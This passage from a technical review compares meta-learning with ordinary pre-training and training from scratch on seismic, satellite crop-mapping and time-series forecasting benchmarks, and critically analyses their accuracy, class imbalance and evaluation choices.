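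Developers often assume that more varied training tasks make a model more adaptable. Myren and colleagues tested this by changing how often each task appeared in meta-training. *Uniform sampling* chose all tasks equally often. *Diverse sampling* kept groups of near-duplicate tasks from dominating training. It used a clustering tree of the training pool and gave a task k branchings from the root a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. A task on its own after two branchings had a weight of 1/4, while one in a dense cluster after six had a weight of 1/64.

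Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks and raised it on the real recordings. The training pool contained two groups of tasks, and by the similarity scores, one was much less like the simulated test tasks than the other. Diverse sampling gave the less similar group more weight, which may explain the drop in accuracy. The same change happened to favour training tasks that were more similar to the real recordings, which may explain the gain. Myren and colleagues conclude that similarity between training and test tasks matters more than diversity for its own sake.

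This agrees with the bound of Fallah and colleagues, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two sampling methods and two test sets. The sampling weights also affected which tasks Myren and colleagues used for validation, and therefore when training stopped. They did not try diverse sampling with ordinary pre-training, which might have gained or lost just as much from it.

Earlier image experiments also showed little benefit from task diversity. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) compared eight ways of sampling tasks for six meta-learning methods, including MAML and Reptile. Two of the sampling methods combined classes with very different features, which raised a measure of diversity to more than twelve times its value under uniform sampling. They did not significantly improve accuracy overall and sometimes reduced it. Repeating a small number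 of tasks throughout training gave results that Kumar and colleagues consider similar to those from uniform sampling.

Part of the disagreement about diversity comes from different uses of the word. For Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, it means variation that tasks do not share. In their linear model, each task has p coefficients, which vary mainly along k directions common to all tasks. The variance is 1 in each shared direction and φ in each of the others, so the shared fraction of the total is

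k / (k + φ(p − k))

With 100 coefficients and 5 shared directions, the fraction is 84% for φ = 0.01 but only 34% for φ = 0.1. Small variations in the other 95 directions can add up to more than the variation in the shared ones. Datta and colleagues show that this fraction, along with the number of tasks and examples, determines how accurately a learner can find the shared directions, and that predictions on new tasks depend on that accuracy. They assume that new tasks have the same shared directions as the old tasks, so their result does not cover a shift in the population.

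Diversity can also mean the range of tasks that training covers, and widening that range sometimes helps a great deal. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies transformers that learn linear tasks from examples in their input. Each task corresponds to a direction on a sphere, and the training tasks fill a cap around one pole. Once the cap extended about 120° from that pole, the models could also solve tasks within 5° of the opposite pole, far outside the training range. Fallah and colleagues had found that adding training tasks did not help with a reversed relationship, but they added tasks of the same kind and did not widen the range. Transformers adapt without gradient steps, so MAML may behave differently. Diverse sampling in SeisTask does not test whether a wider range would help, because it only reweights existing tasks.

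In the radio benchmark, Li and colleagues found that a wider range of training conditions slightly reduced the accuracy of meta-learned models but increased their advantage over a model trained on all the data together. The comparison shows that adapting becomes more valuable as conditions vary more. It can't show that adaptation requires meta-learning, because the model trained on all the data was not fine-tuned. SeisTask tests that question better because it includes a fine-tuned baseline.

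### How far the results extend

The real recordings scored as moderately similar to SeisTask on the similarity measure, yet models adapted to them more slowly than to the simulated test tasks. Myren and colleagues infer that the effective shift was larger than the score indicated. A developer who used the score to decide how many labels to collect for a new kind of data might therefore collect too few.

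The error bars are also probably too narrow. Myren and colleagues calculate them as if a network's errors on different tasks were independent, but they adapted the same 20 networks to every test task, and a network that trained unusually well would probably do better on most of them. In the extreme case, where accuracy on all 102 simulated test tasks rises and falls together from one network to the next, the correct intervals would be about ten times as wide (√102 ≈ 10.1). The bars also omit the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. The broad patterns across network sizes and amounts of data are more reliable than any small gap between two curves.

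Even the largest network was small by current standards, and Myren and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of the kind common in scientific work. They did not test full MAML or vary the number of training tasks. They also did not vary the proportion of each class, although a monitoring station records far more noise than earthquakes.

Myren and colleagues motivate the benchmark partly by changes over time, such as sensor drift and varying environmental conditions, but neither test set separates old data from new. The simulator's settings have no order in time, and the real tasks are grouped by signal strength. A chronological test could use the same classifier and methods, with meta-training on a station's earlier recordings and adaptation to its later ones. There would probably be far fewer distinct conditions to learn from, because the agency's archive covers only five years of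 weather, while SeisTask provides 141 combinations of settings for training and validation.

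## Satellite-mapping tests in new regions

Three studies address a problem similar to the agency's, using real satellite data from places the model had not trained on. Each compares MAML with ordinary pre-training and with training from scratch. The first two, from 2020 and 2022, use small networks and are now mainly of historical interest. The third, which uses a transformer and farmers' crop declarations, is closest to the agency's situation.

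### Land cover in unseen parts of the world

In *Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Land Cover Classification*, Rußwurm, Wang and colleagues (2020) used Sen12MS, a collection of optical and radar images from 125 regions around the world in four seasons. They cut the images into tiles about 1.3 km across and labelled each tile with its most common land cover, using ten classes such as forest, grassland and urban land. Each task consisted of four classes from one region in one season. They divided the regions into separate groups for meta-training, choosing settings and testing, so every test task came from a region new to the model.

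With no labels from the new region, MAML did poorly, as we would expect from the two-task example, while the pre-trained network classified 55% of tiles correctly. With one labelled tile per class, MAML reached 74% and the pre-trained network 59%. With ten per class, the scores were 80% and 66%. MAML also clearly outperformed training from scratch at every number of labels.

The comparison was reasonably fair to the pre-trained network, which trained on the same batches of tiles as MAML. Rußwurm and colleagues chose the network's step size and number of gradient steps (up to 100) on the validation regions, separately for each number of labels.

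Part of MAML's jump from zero labels to one may come from learning which classes a task contains, rather than how the region looks. The network has ten outputs, one per land-cover class, but each task uses only four classes, and the labelled tiles show which four. Meta-training rewards the network for using this information in every round, while ordinary pre-training never does. The agency would benefit less from this information because it usually already knows which crops farmers grow in a district.

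### How the loss changes along one gradient

To compare the two starting points, Rußwurm and colleagues calculated a gradient from one support set and moved the parameters along it by different amounts. They measured the loss on four query sets from the same region and season.

From MAML's starting point, the loss began high, fell steadily, and was low on all four query sets for any step size between 0.1 and 1. From the pre-trained starting point, only steps below about 0.05 helped, and on two of the four query sets not adapting at all would have been better. MAML's wider range of workable step sizes is a practical advantage because the agency has no labels to spare for tuning. But the measurement covers only one gradient in one region, and doesn't show what happens when a pre-trained network takes many small steps, with the gradient recomputed at each one.

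In a related test, Rußwurm and colleagues adapted the MAML network to each of 1,000 one-shot tasks with the same four classes, then projected the adapted parameters onto two dimensions. The parameters for tasks from Poland and South Sudan fell in visibly different places. They conclude that each region has its own best parameters, but the experiment shows only that the first gradient step points in a different direction in each region.

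### A second test with and without a shift

Their other experiment used DeepGlobe, a set of 803 satellite images at half-metre resolution in which people had labelled the land cover of every area. Each image was a task. In the one-shot case, the model received the labels for a square 153 metres wide, or 1/64 of the image, and then labelled other parts of the same image.

The images have no coordinates, so Rußwurm and colleagues could not split them by region. They first split the images at random, then made a second split by grouping them into six clusters of similar appearance and assigning whole clusters to training, validation or testing. In the clustered split, the training images were mostly farmland and the test images mostly forest.

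Pre-training performed best on the random split, particularly when there were few labelled tiles for meta-training. MAML caught up as the number of labelled squares grew from one to five, while fine-tuning did not improve the pre-trained network. Every method did worse on the clustered split, but MAML adapted better than the pre-trained network. The paper concludes that meta-learning helps when the source and target data differ, and that ordinary training remains suitable when they don't.

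Much of the difference between the two clusters was in class frequencies, so this was partly a test of label shift. The pre-trained network kept predicting farmland in images that were mostly forest. MAML adapted closely to the labelled square, which helped when the square was typical of the image. When the square contained no farmland, MAML could fail to recognise any farmland in the rest of the image. A single labelled square shows roughly how common each class is, which a balanced support set can't do, but this estimate can be wrong when the square is atypical.

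### TIML on maize, coffee and cropland

Tseng and colleagues tested TIML, the variant of MAML that adjusts the starting point using a task's location and crop category, on CropHarvest. This dataset has 90,480 labelled points from around the world, each with a year of monthly satellite and weather data. They divided the points by country and crop into 525 training and validation tasks, and held back three for testing. The test tasks were to distinguish maize in Kenya and coffee in Brazil from everything else, and cropland in Togo from other land.

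These tasks have only two classes but many more labels than the agency could collect, with 1,345 training points in Kenya, 794 in Brazil and 1,319 in Togo. Tseng and colleagues scored the models by AUC and F1. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and it depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction. The random forest in the table is a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

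| Method | Kenya AUC | Kenya F1 | Brazil AUC | Brazil F1 | Togo AUC | Togo F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.578 | 0.559 | 0.941 | 0.000 | 0.892 | 0.756 |
| Training from scratch | 0.329 | 0.782 | 0.898 | 0.764 | 0.861 | 0.720 |
| Pre-training | 0.694 | 0.819 | 0.820 | 0.619 | 0.894 | 0.713 |
| MAML | 0.729 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.496 | 0.878 | 0.662 |
| TIML | 0.794 | 0.838 | 0.988 | 0.835 | 0.890 | 0.732 |

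(The paper also prints averages over the three countries, but several do not match the country scores. MAML's AUC averages 0.813, for example, where the paper has 0.843.)

TIML was clearly best in Brazil and, by AUC, in Kenya. In Togo, the methods scored similarly, and the random forest had the highest F1. In the test closest to the agency's twenty fields, Tseng and colleagues reduced the training data to 20 points, half of them positive, and TIML had the highest AUC in both Kenya and Togo.

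Standard MAML did less well. In Brazil, its F1 was 0.496, compared with 0.764 for training from scratch, and pre-training also did worse than training from scratch. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the Brazilian data differ too much from the other tasks. If so, this is another case, like the drift example, where a starting point learned elsewhere does harm.

The F1 scores need careful interpretation because the class shares in the training and test data are very different. In Brazil, coffee makes up 21 of the 794 training points (under 3%) but 25% of the test pixels. The random forest ranked the pixels well but gave none of them a probability above the cut-off, so its F1 was zero. In Kenya, 64% of the test pixels are maize, so a map that labelled every pixel maize would have an F1 of 0.78. The model trained from scratch also scored 0.78, with an AUC well below chance.

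A variant of the experiment also suggests that the cut-off matters. With the forgetting rule but no information about location or crop, MAML had an AUC of 0.977 in Brazil but an F1 of only 0.473. It ranked coffee above other land almost perfectly, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. TIML's advantage in F1 therefore comes partly from a better cut-off, which a developer might also get by adjusting for known crop shares.

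The pre-training baseline was also weak because it learned only to tell crops from other land, whereas MAML's training tasks included specific crops. The standard errors over ten runs are tiny, but they don't reflect the small number of test fields (45 in Kenya and 66 in Brazil). Pixels in the same field look alike, so a few unusual fields could change the scores noticeably.

### EuroCropsML: from Latvia to Estonia

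*EUROCROPSML* (Reuss, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first dataset designed to benchmark few-shot crop classification across countries. It covers 706,683 fields in Estonia, Latvia and Portugal, with 176 crop classes taken from farmers' declarations and a year of satellite measurements for each field.

For the benchmark, Reuss and colleagues trained models on data from Latvia, or from Latvia and Portugal together, and then adapted them to Estonia. They gave every method the same small transformer. Estonia has 127 classes, and the 46 that do not occur in Latvia account for only about 10% of Estonian fields.

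The experiment differs from the agency's problem in several ways. A 20-shot support set has up to 20 fields for each of the 127 classes, or as many as 2,540 in total. The models also train on these fields for up to 200 passes, rather than for a few gradient steps. The experiment uses another 1,000 labelled Estonian fields to choose learning rates and decide when to stop training. An agency that could label 1,000 extra fields would probably train on them instead.

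Meta-training was also very unlike the final task. Reuss and colleagues drew tasks with 4 or 10 classes from six Latvian regions, adding five Portuguese regions in the second scenario. They reset the final layer for each task because the classes changed. MAML therefore learned a starting point for separating a few crop classes in one or a few steps, but the researchers then began a long training run from it on all 127 classes.

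These are the accuracies for three of the methods, averaged over five runs:

| Labels per class | From scratch | Pre-training, Latvia | MAML, Latvia | Pre-training, Latvia and Portugal | MAML, Latvia and Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 14.3% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 20.3% | 25.9% | 12.3% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 43.8% | 25.4% | 39.0% | 24.9% | 36.6% |
| 20 | 49.0% | 36.5% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 45.2% |
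| 100 | 51.8% | 46.4% | 55.2% | 40.5% | 51.7% |
| 200 | 57.3% | 50.3% | 61.1% | 47.3% | 56.8% |
| 500 | 63.2% | 57.5% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 63.7% |

MAML was more accurate than ordinary pre-training in every row, with either set of source countries. It was less accurate than training from scratch at 5 and 10 labels per class, and only slightly more accurate at 20. Pre-training on Latvia gave lower accuracy than not using Latvian data. For comparison, a model trained from scratch on all 105,543 Estonian training fields scored 78.7%.

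### Half of Estonia's fields are meadow

A single class, meadow and pasture, contains 84,104 of the 175,906 Estonian fields (48%), so a model that assigned every field to that class would score 48%. At 20 labels per class, training from scratch scored one point above this baseline, MAML three points above it, and pre-training well below it.

For this reason, Reuss and colleagues also report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

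κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the accuracy, and c is the accuracy expected if the model made the same number of predictions for each class but assigned them to fields at random. A model that always predicts meadow has a = c, so its kappa is 0, and a perfect model has a kappa of 1.

The table gives results for all methods at 20 labels per class, after training on Latvia alone. The second column shows the standard deviation over the five runs. The last two columns show accuracy on crops that also grow in Latvia, excluding meadow, and on crops absent from the Latvian data.

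| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Shared crops except meadow | Crops absent from Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 49.0% ± 2.0 | 0.25 | 17% | 2% |
| Pre-training | 36.5% ± 8.1 | 0.27 | 33% | 15% |
| MAML | 50.7% ± 5.7 | 0.36 | 34% | 6% |
| FOMAML | 47.6% ± 3.9 | 0.30 | 21% | 2% |
| ANIL | 49.0% ± 6.9 | 0.36 | 36% | 7% |
| TIML with encoder | 42.3% ± 6.7 | 0.27 | 18% | 5% |
| TIML without encoder | 45.6% ± 5.8 | 0.31 | 31% | 6% |

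MAML and ANIL clearly outperform training from scratch on kappa, and pre-training no longer trails it. Most of the accuracy of training from scratch came from meadow. With meadow excluded, pre-training was about as accurate as MAML on the shared crops and more accurate on the new ones.

Combined with the class shares, these figures imply that MAML recognised roughly 75% of the meadows, the model trained from scratch 87% and the pre-trained model only 44%. Meadow accounts for essentially all of MAML's 14-point lead over pre-training. The accuracies and kappas also imply that the pre-trained model classified roughly 28% of fields as meadow, MAML 47% and the model trained from scratch 67%, compared with a true share of 48%.

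The way the researchers prepared the Latvian data may explain part of this. To stop meadow from dominating, they cut it to the median frequency of the other classes. Judging by the totals, this left about 125 of 215,026 Latvian meadows. Meadow therefore made up less than 0.1% of the data in ordinary pre-training, while other crops had thousands of examples. The meta-learning methods used the same fields but picked the classes for each task with equal probability, so meadow came up about as often as any other class in a region. The pre-trained network may have had too few examples of meadow, which later made up half the test. Reuss and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a developer could test it by giving each class equal weight in ordinary pre-training.

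The choice of training settings is another likely reason why the model trained from scratch predicts meadow for most fields. Meadow makes up only about 1% of a 20-shot support set, so the labels alone would not lead a model to do this. But meadow is much more common in the 1,000 validation fields, which have the real class frequencies. Reuss and colleagues chose the learning rates and stopping point by accuracy on those fields, which favours whichever version of a weak model predicts meadow most often.

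Mohammadi, Belgiu and Stein (2024) adapted eight few-shot methods to crop mapping in *Few-shot learning for crop mapping from satellite image time series*. Their study is among those that recommend testing on uneven class shares. A balanced test set can hide problems that appear when some classes are much more common than others.

### Adding Portugal to the training data

When a second country was added to the Latvian training data, MAML's accuracy on Estonian fields at 20 labels per class fell from 50.7% to 45.2%, and that of pre-training fell from 36.5% to 29.2%. This happened even though the second country added crops that Latvia lacks and cut the share of Estonian fields with unfamiliar classes from about 10% to 2%. Training from scratch, which uses no foreign data, was then the most accurate method at 1, 5, 10 and 20 labels per class.

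Kappa again changes the ranking. ANIL had a higher kappa than training from scratch at all four of these sizes, for example 0.33 against 0.25 at 20 labels per class. The accuracy results are therefore weaker evidence against meta-learning than they appear, because training from scratch led on accuracy while still mostly predicting meadow. Most methods scored lower after Portugal was added to the training data, which is more informative because both versions of each method were tested on the same Estonian fields.

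Reuss and colleagues list several possible reasons. Portugal has a Mediterranean climate and drier, rockier soils, its farmers irrigate and treat the soil differently, and the same crop grows at a different time of year. The results for individual groups of crops fit these explanations, since training on a crop in Portugal evidently did little to help a model recognise it in Estonia. Some classes occur in Estonia and Portugal but not in Latvia, so a model can have learned them only from Portuguese fields. With 20 labels per class, MAML recognised just 3.5% of the Estonian fields in this group, and pre-training recognised 9.5%.

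This result agrees with the bound of Fallah and colleagues and with the seismic benchmark, where similarity between training and test tasks mattered more than diversity. However, the experiment can't show how well a model transfers from Portugal to Estonia, because the training data always included Latvia. It shows only that Portuguese data were a poor addition to Latvian data.

Reuss and colleagues suggest that TIML's results were mediocre because its encoder, which received only field coordinates, learned patterns tied too closely to particular places. Estonia also lies north of all the training regions, so the encoder had to extrapolate to coordinates outside its training range. CropHarvest's training tasks came from all over the world, which may be one reason location was more useful there.

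### How certain the ranking is

The results come from only five runs and varied widely between them. With one label per class, training from scratch scored 17% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the order of the methods in that row means little. At 20 labels per class, MAML leads training from scratch by 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7. MAML's lead over pre-training is unlikely to be chance, since it is about three times the standard error of that lead. The runs differ in factors such as the initial parameters and the order of the training batches, so the spread may not include the effect of which fields were labelled.

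The choice of settings affected accuracy by as much as many of the differences between methods. Reuss and colleagues meta-trained MAML in six ways, varying the number of classes, labels and inner steps. At 20 labels per class, the six versions averaged between 36.1% and 46.5%. MAML's reported 50.7% is higher than any of these, apparently because the best settings could differ from run to run. Training from scratch averaged 48.6% with its best single tuning scheme, and selection added only 0.4 points. A developer who had to choose one version of MAML in advance might have seen no accuracy advantage over training from scratch.

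The best versions mostly used four classes, one label per class and four inner steps. Meta-training with more classes or more labels per task usually didn't help, even though it made the training tasks more like the Estonian one.

Freezing the body of the MAML network tests whether old features are good enough for a new region. When the researchers did this and trained only a new final layer, accuracy at 20 labels per class was 38.6%, compared with 49.3% when the body could also change, with its own learning rate. All the other methods also did worse with a frozen body, including ANIL, whose meta-training adapts only the final layer. MAML's loss of about ten points is much larger than the average three-point loss in the image tests of Guo and colleagues. With far more than twenty labels in total, the transformer could evidently learn useful new features, even though Latvia and Estonia are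 neighbours. The agency may not have enough labels to do the same.

All of these figures also come from a single target, Estonia, which is treated as one large task with support and test fields scattered at random over the whole country. The benchmark therefore does not measure how much the ranking would vary between countries, or between districts in Estonia. It also assumes that someone can collect labels evenly across the country. If surveyors visit only the places that are easy to reach, the support set will be less representative, as in the simulated survey of Vaucluse.

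### What meta-learning costs

On one machine with a single graphics card, pre-training on Latvia took 0.73 hours, while MAML took 5.3 hours, FOMAML 4.1 and ANIL 3.8. Adding Portugal raised the pre-training time to 2.9 hours but barely changed the meta-learning times, because the number of meta-training tasks was fixed at 100,000. MAML took about seven times as long as pre-training with Latvia alone, and less than twice as long with both countries. Adapting any of the models to Estonia took minutes.

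The few hours of computing that MAML needs would not stop an agency from using it, but they exclude tuning, which is a bigger burden. Reuss and colleagues ran 36 trials to set the learning rates for each version of meta-training. They advise researchers to establish a baseline with ordinary pre-training before trying meta-learning.

### Later results with a stronger baseline

A later version of the benchmark adds self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on satellite data without crop labels. According to the summary in *Mind the Gap* (Reuss, Gikalo and Körner, 2026), meta-learning still did better than both ordinary pre-training and self-supervised learning, but no method overcame the mismatch between a balanced support set and an unbalanced test set.

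*Mind the Gap* tackles this mismatch directly. At each training step, the method, called DirPA, draws a random set of class shares π and changes the model's class scores z before calculating the loss:

z' = z + τ log π

The number τ sets the strength of the score adjustment. Classes with larger random shares get higher scores, and the shares change at every step, so the model trains under many different crop mixes. The model makes its predictions without the adjustment.

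With 20 labels per class in Estonia, this raised the accuracy of a model pre-trained on Latvia from 47.0% to 59.4%, and its kappa from 0.38 to 0.47. For a model trained from scratch, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.7%. However, initial results suggest that scores which count every crop equally got worse. The method also partly depends on the real crop shares, because its settings, including τ, were tuned on 1,000 validation fields in which meadow is as common as in the rest of the country.

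The 59.4% is not directly comparable with MAML's 50.7%, because *Mind the Gap* uses corrected crop labels and new support sets, and lets training continue for 15 passes without improvement instead of 5. It also doesn't test MAML, which might benefit from the same adjustment.

Without DirPA, pre-training was 3.4 points ahead of training from scratch here, whereas it was 12.5 points behind in the original benchmark. It also led here at every other number of labels except ten. The finding that pre-training on Latvia does worse than training from scratch therefore depends on details of the set-up, and MAML's large lead over pre-training might too.

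### Why the studies disagree

| | Sen12MS | CropHarvest | EuroCropsML, 20-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training tasks | Regions worldwide | Countries worldwide | Latvia, with or without Portugal |
| Classes in a test task | 4 | 2 | Up to 127 |
| Labels for adaptation | 4 to 40 | 794 to 1,345 | Up to 2,540 |
| MAML against pre-training | Far ahead | Mixed | Ahead |
| MAML against training from scratch | Far ahead | Mixed | About level in accuracy, ahead in kappa |

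The number of labels probably explains much of the last row. Forty tiles are too few to train an image classifier from random parameters, so almost any sensible starting point should help. With a thousand fields or more, a small network can learn a lot from random parameters, so a starting point learned elsewhere helps less.

Sen12MS also suited MAML because its training regions were so varied. The training and test regions are both spread across the world, so a new region probably differs from the training regions in much the same way as they differ from each other. Meta-learning is designed for this lower-level shift. The Latvian training data covered just six regions of one small country, and moving to Estonia changed the crops and farming rules for the whole population of tasks. Distance matters too, but it can't fully explain the results, since MAML's clearest success was on regions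 scattered over the globe and its lead was smaller between two neighbouring countries.

The tests also differed in how much the classes overlapped between regions. Sen12MS used the same ten land-cover classes everywhere, so a network could keep its final layer when it moved to a new region. In EuroCropsML, the final layer was trained from scratch and had to learn many crops the model had never seen. Pre-training did best on those crops, perhaps because the pre-trained model had learned to separate all the Latvian classes at once, whereas MAML had compared only four or ten at a time.

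The networks and adaptation procedures also differed. The Sen12MS study used a small convolutional network, the CropHarvest study a recurrent network, and the EuroCropsML study a transformer. No study ran two of these on the same data, so the effect of this choice is unknown. Long training on the support set may reduce MAML's advantage, because MAML's meta-training optimises the result after a few adaptation steps.

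Differences in class frequencies affected every test except Sen12MS, and none of the three studies separated a method's ability to recognise land cover from its estimate of how common each class is. Separating the two would be worthwhile for the agency, because if a correction based on official crop statistics, like the one Kluger and colleagues used, removed most of MAML's lead over pre-training in Estonia, the agency could use pre-training, which is simpler.

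### No test of a later year

EuroCropsML uses satellite data from 2021 only, so the Latvian training fields and the Estonian test fields come from the same growing season, with similar weather. By contrast, when the agency maps a familiar district in a new year, the weather changes but the soils and most farming practices stay the same. Rußwurm and colleagues split Sen12MS by region, so their test doesn't isolate a change of season or year either. CropHarvest's crop tasks are divided by country and crop, and the DeepGlobe images by appearance.

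The Portuguese data come closest to such a change. Crops there reach the same growth stage on different dates than in Estonia, somewhat as they do after an unusually warm spring. But Portugal differs from Estonia in so many other ways that researchers can't attribute the loss of accuracy to timing. EuroCrops 2.0, a newer release of the underlying declarations, covers several years, so researchers could train on a country's earlier seasons and adapt to a later one from the same country.

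## Forecasting tests on new series and later windows

The satellite tests drew each task's support and query sets from the same season. In a forecasting test, the values to predict always come after the values used for adaptation, much as the agency's June map comes after its May field labels.

Suppose a supermarket has sold a new product for eight weeks and wants to forecast daily sales for the next four. The product's sales record is a *time series*, and forecasting it is one task. A developer splits the record into four-week windows. The earlier windows form the support set, and the next window is the query. For meta-training, the developer splits the records of older products in the same way, where sales in the query window are already known.

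The query window is therefore later than the support windows of the same series, but it doesn't have to be later than the meta-training data. A developer could meta-train on one product's sales from 2023 and test on another product's sales from 2022. That would show whether the model can handle an unfamiliar product, but not an unfamiliar year.

### How temporal MAML builds a task

In *TMAML*, Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel adapt MAML to series with little or no history, such as the sales of a newly launched product or the consumption of a newly connected electricity customer. Write H for the number of time steps in a forecast and K for the number of past windows of that length. (K counts windows here, rather than labelled examples per class.) A training task is a stretch of (K + 1)H consecutive steps from one series. With H = 28 days and K = 2, the stretch is 84 days long, and meta-training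 uses it as follows:

1. In the inner loop, the model predicts days 29–56 from days 1–28 and takes ten gradient steps to reduce its error.
2. The adapted model predicts days 57–84 from days 1–56.
3. The outer loop uses the error from step 2 to improve the initialisation, with the first-order update of FOMAML.

For a new product, the developer carries out the first two steps on its own sales, and days 57–84 are the real forecast.

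The inner loop has only one example to learn from, however long the history, because its only target is the most recent known window. With K = 1, the model has to predict that window without past sales as input, although it will have a window of past sales when it makes the real forecast. Janssens and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch may make meta-training unstable. With K = 0, the model has nothing to adapt on.

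They used a temporal fusion transformer, a forecasting network that accepts a history of any length, including none. It also takes information known in advance, such as weekdays and promotions, and fixed attributes, such as a product's category. For comparison, they pre-trained the same network in the ordinary way on the same stretches of data, then fine-tuned it on each test series with the same ten gradient steps.

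| Data | What each series records | Forecast length | History | Training series | Test series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita | Daily sales of a product in one Ecuadorian shop | 28 days | 0–3 windows | 50 | 1,000 |
| M5 | Daily sales of a product in California | 28 days | 0–3 windows | 50 | 1,000 |
| Electricity | Hourly consumption of one client | 24 hours | 0–7 windows | 20 | 200 |

Janssens and colleagues kept the training sets small to imitate a company with little data. But they used 500 validation series for each retail dataset, and 85 for electricity, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A company with 550 product histories would probably train on most of them.

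### Scoring a range of forecasts

The models predict nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each time step. Sales should stay at or below the predicted 0.9 quantile 90% of the time. For a quantile level τ, a prediction q and an actual value y, the *quantile loss* is

τ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

If the predicted 0.9 quantile is 20 units, actual sales of 25 give a loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while sales of 15 give 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The loss is nine times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, because sales should rarely exceed the 0.9 quantile.

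The *weighted quantile loss* for a series adds up these losses over the forecast window, doubles the sum, divides it by the total of the actual values, and averages the result over the nine levels. At the median, the doubled loss is the absolute error, so this part of the score is the total absolute error as a share of total sales. Janssens and colleagues weight all series equally when averaging the score, so a slow-selling product counts as much as a popular one.

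The *mean absolute calibration error* measures how closely the predicted quantiles match observed frequencies. It is the average of |C_τ − τ| over the nine levels, where C_τ is the share of actual values at or below the predicted τ-quantile. If sales are at or below the 0.9 quantile on only 80% of days, the error at that level is 0.1. Because C_τ pools all the series, opposite errors can cancel out. A model that predicts too much for slow sellers and too little for popular products may still be well calibrated overall.

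Janssens and colleagues also included a naive forecast, which repeats the quantiles of the values in the K history windows at every forecast step. If there is no history, it uses the quantiles of all the training data. It uses no neural network and ignores the order of the values.

### Ahead of pre-training, but rarely of the naive forecast

Janssens and colleagues compared the weighted quantile losses at each length of history. They resampled the test series 1,000 times and counted a win or loss only when the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

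| Data | Against pre-training: wins, ties, losses | Against naive forecast: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Favorita | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| M5 | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Electricity | 4, 3, 1 | 0, 7, 1 |
| Total | 11, 4, 1 | 2, 10, 4 |

On Favorita, temporal MAML had a 25–41% lower loss than ordinary pre-training, but the naive forecast was significantly better than temporal MAML with one, two or three windows of history. Ignoring the archive would therefore have been better, as in the toy model of drift. On M5, temporal MAML beat the naive forecast by 7.4% with no history and by 1.3% with three windows.

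The results with no history also raise doubts about why Temporal MAML beats pre-training. It has no inner loop in this case, so both methods train the network to minimise the same loss on the same data, yet Temporal MAML still won on all three datasets. The gain must come from something else, such as Temporal MAML's smaller batches, its rule of using each series at most once per batch, or luck in training, since Janssens and colleagues trained each model only once. On Favorita, they also gave Temporal MAML an outer step size one tenth of that used for pre-training. Most of these differences remain when there is history to adapt on, so they may also explain some of the other eight wins.

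On electricity, Temporal MAML was never significantly better than the naive forecast, which should have been easy to beat. The naive forecast pools all the hours in the history, so it predicts the same range for 3 a.m. as for 6 p.m., while Temporal MAML receives the hour as an input. A simple forecast that used the same hour on previous days would probably have been a harder test.

Janssens and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak results against the naive forecast. Favorita's products may be too varied for one product's sales to help much in predicting another's, and the network had few fixed attributes for relating them. The researchers also did not rescale each series, so the model had to learn how much a product sells as well as how its sales change over time.

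The way they prepared the Favorita data may have made forecasting harder. They took the logarithm of sales, with a floor of 10⁻⁸ because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a day without sales becomes −18.4 and a day with one sale becomes 0. If days without sales are common, the network has to fit very large jumps, but the naive forecast is unaffected because the logarithm preserves the order of the values. On M5, they used log(1 + y), which turns the same two days into 0 and 0.69, and the network did at least as well as the naive forecast. They did not test whether the transformation matters.

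Temporal MAML did better on calibration. On Favorita, its calibration error fell from 0.065 with one window to 0.024 with three, and it was the best-calibrated method at each of these lengths. On M5, it was better calibrated than the naive forecast throughout but not consistently better than pre-training. A shop that uses the 0.9 quantile to decide how much stock to hold might accept a slightly higher forecast loss in return for better-calibrated quantiles.

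### New products, only eight weeks later

Janssens and colleagues used different series for training, validation and testing, and scored the validation and test forecasts on windows after the end of the training data. On M5, the training data run from 30 January 2011 to 1 February 2016, and the scored window for the test products runs from 29 March to 25 April 2016. These dates leave a gap of 56 days, or two forecast lengths, although the paper's description implies a gap of one. In the electricity data, where a forecast covers one day, the same spacing would leave a gap of only a day or two.

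The experiment therefore mainly tests unseen series. The M5 model was trained on other products sold in the same state, with data that covers five earlier springs and ends eight weeks before the test. Prices and shopping habits may change in eight weeks, but they have much less time to change than they would over a year. Every M5 test product is scored on the same window, so the experiment samples later conditions only once, however many products it includes. Resampling the products does not capture how much the results would vary from month to month.

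The M5 data would allow a stronger test of how a model's accuracy changes over time. A researcher could meta-train one model on four years of sales ending in February 2015 and another on four years ending in February 2016, then test both on the same products in April 2016. The difference in their accuracy would show how much accuracy is lost when the training data are a year older.

Janssens and colleagues simulated new products by hiding the earlier sales of established ones. They acknowledge that a newly launched product may behave differently in its first weeks.

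### Electricity load over the same eighteen months

An earlier study used longer histories but did not separate the training and test periods. Tsoumplekas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Load Forecasting Under Data Scarcity in Smart Grids*, forecast the combined electricity consumption of groups of 50 European customers, recorded every 15 minutes. The model predicts the next day's consumption from one week of measurements. Each series is a task, with its last seven days as the query set.

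The meta-training set has 40 series of two to four months, and the test set has 240 series of one to three months. Both sets come from the same period, October 2020 to April 2022, and the test series start in almost every month of it. When the model forecasts a cold week in January 2021, it may have trained on other customers' consumption in that same week or in the following winter.

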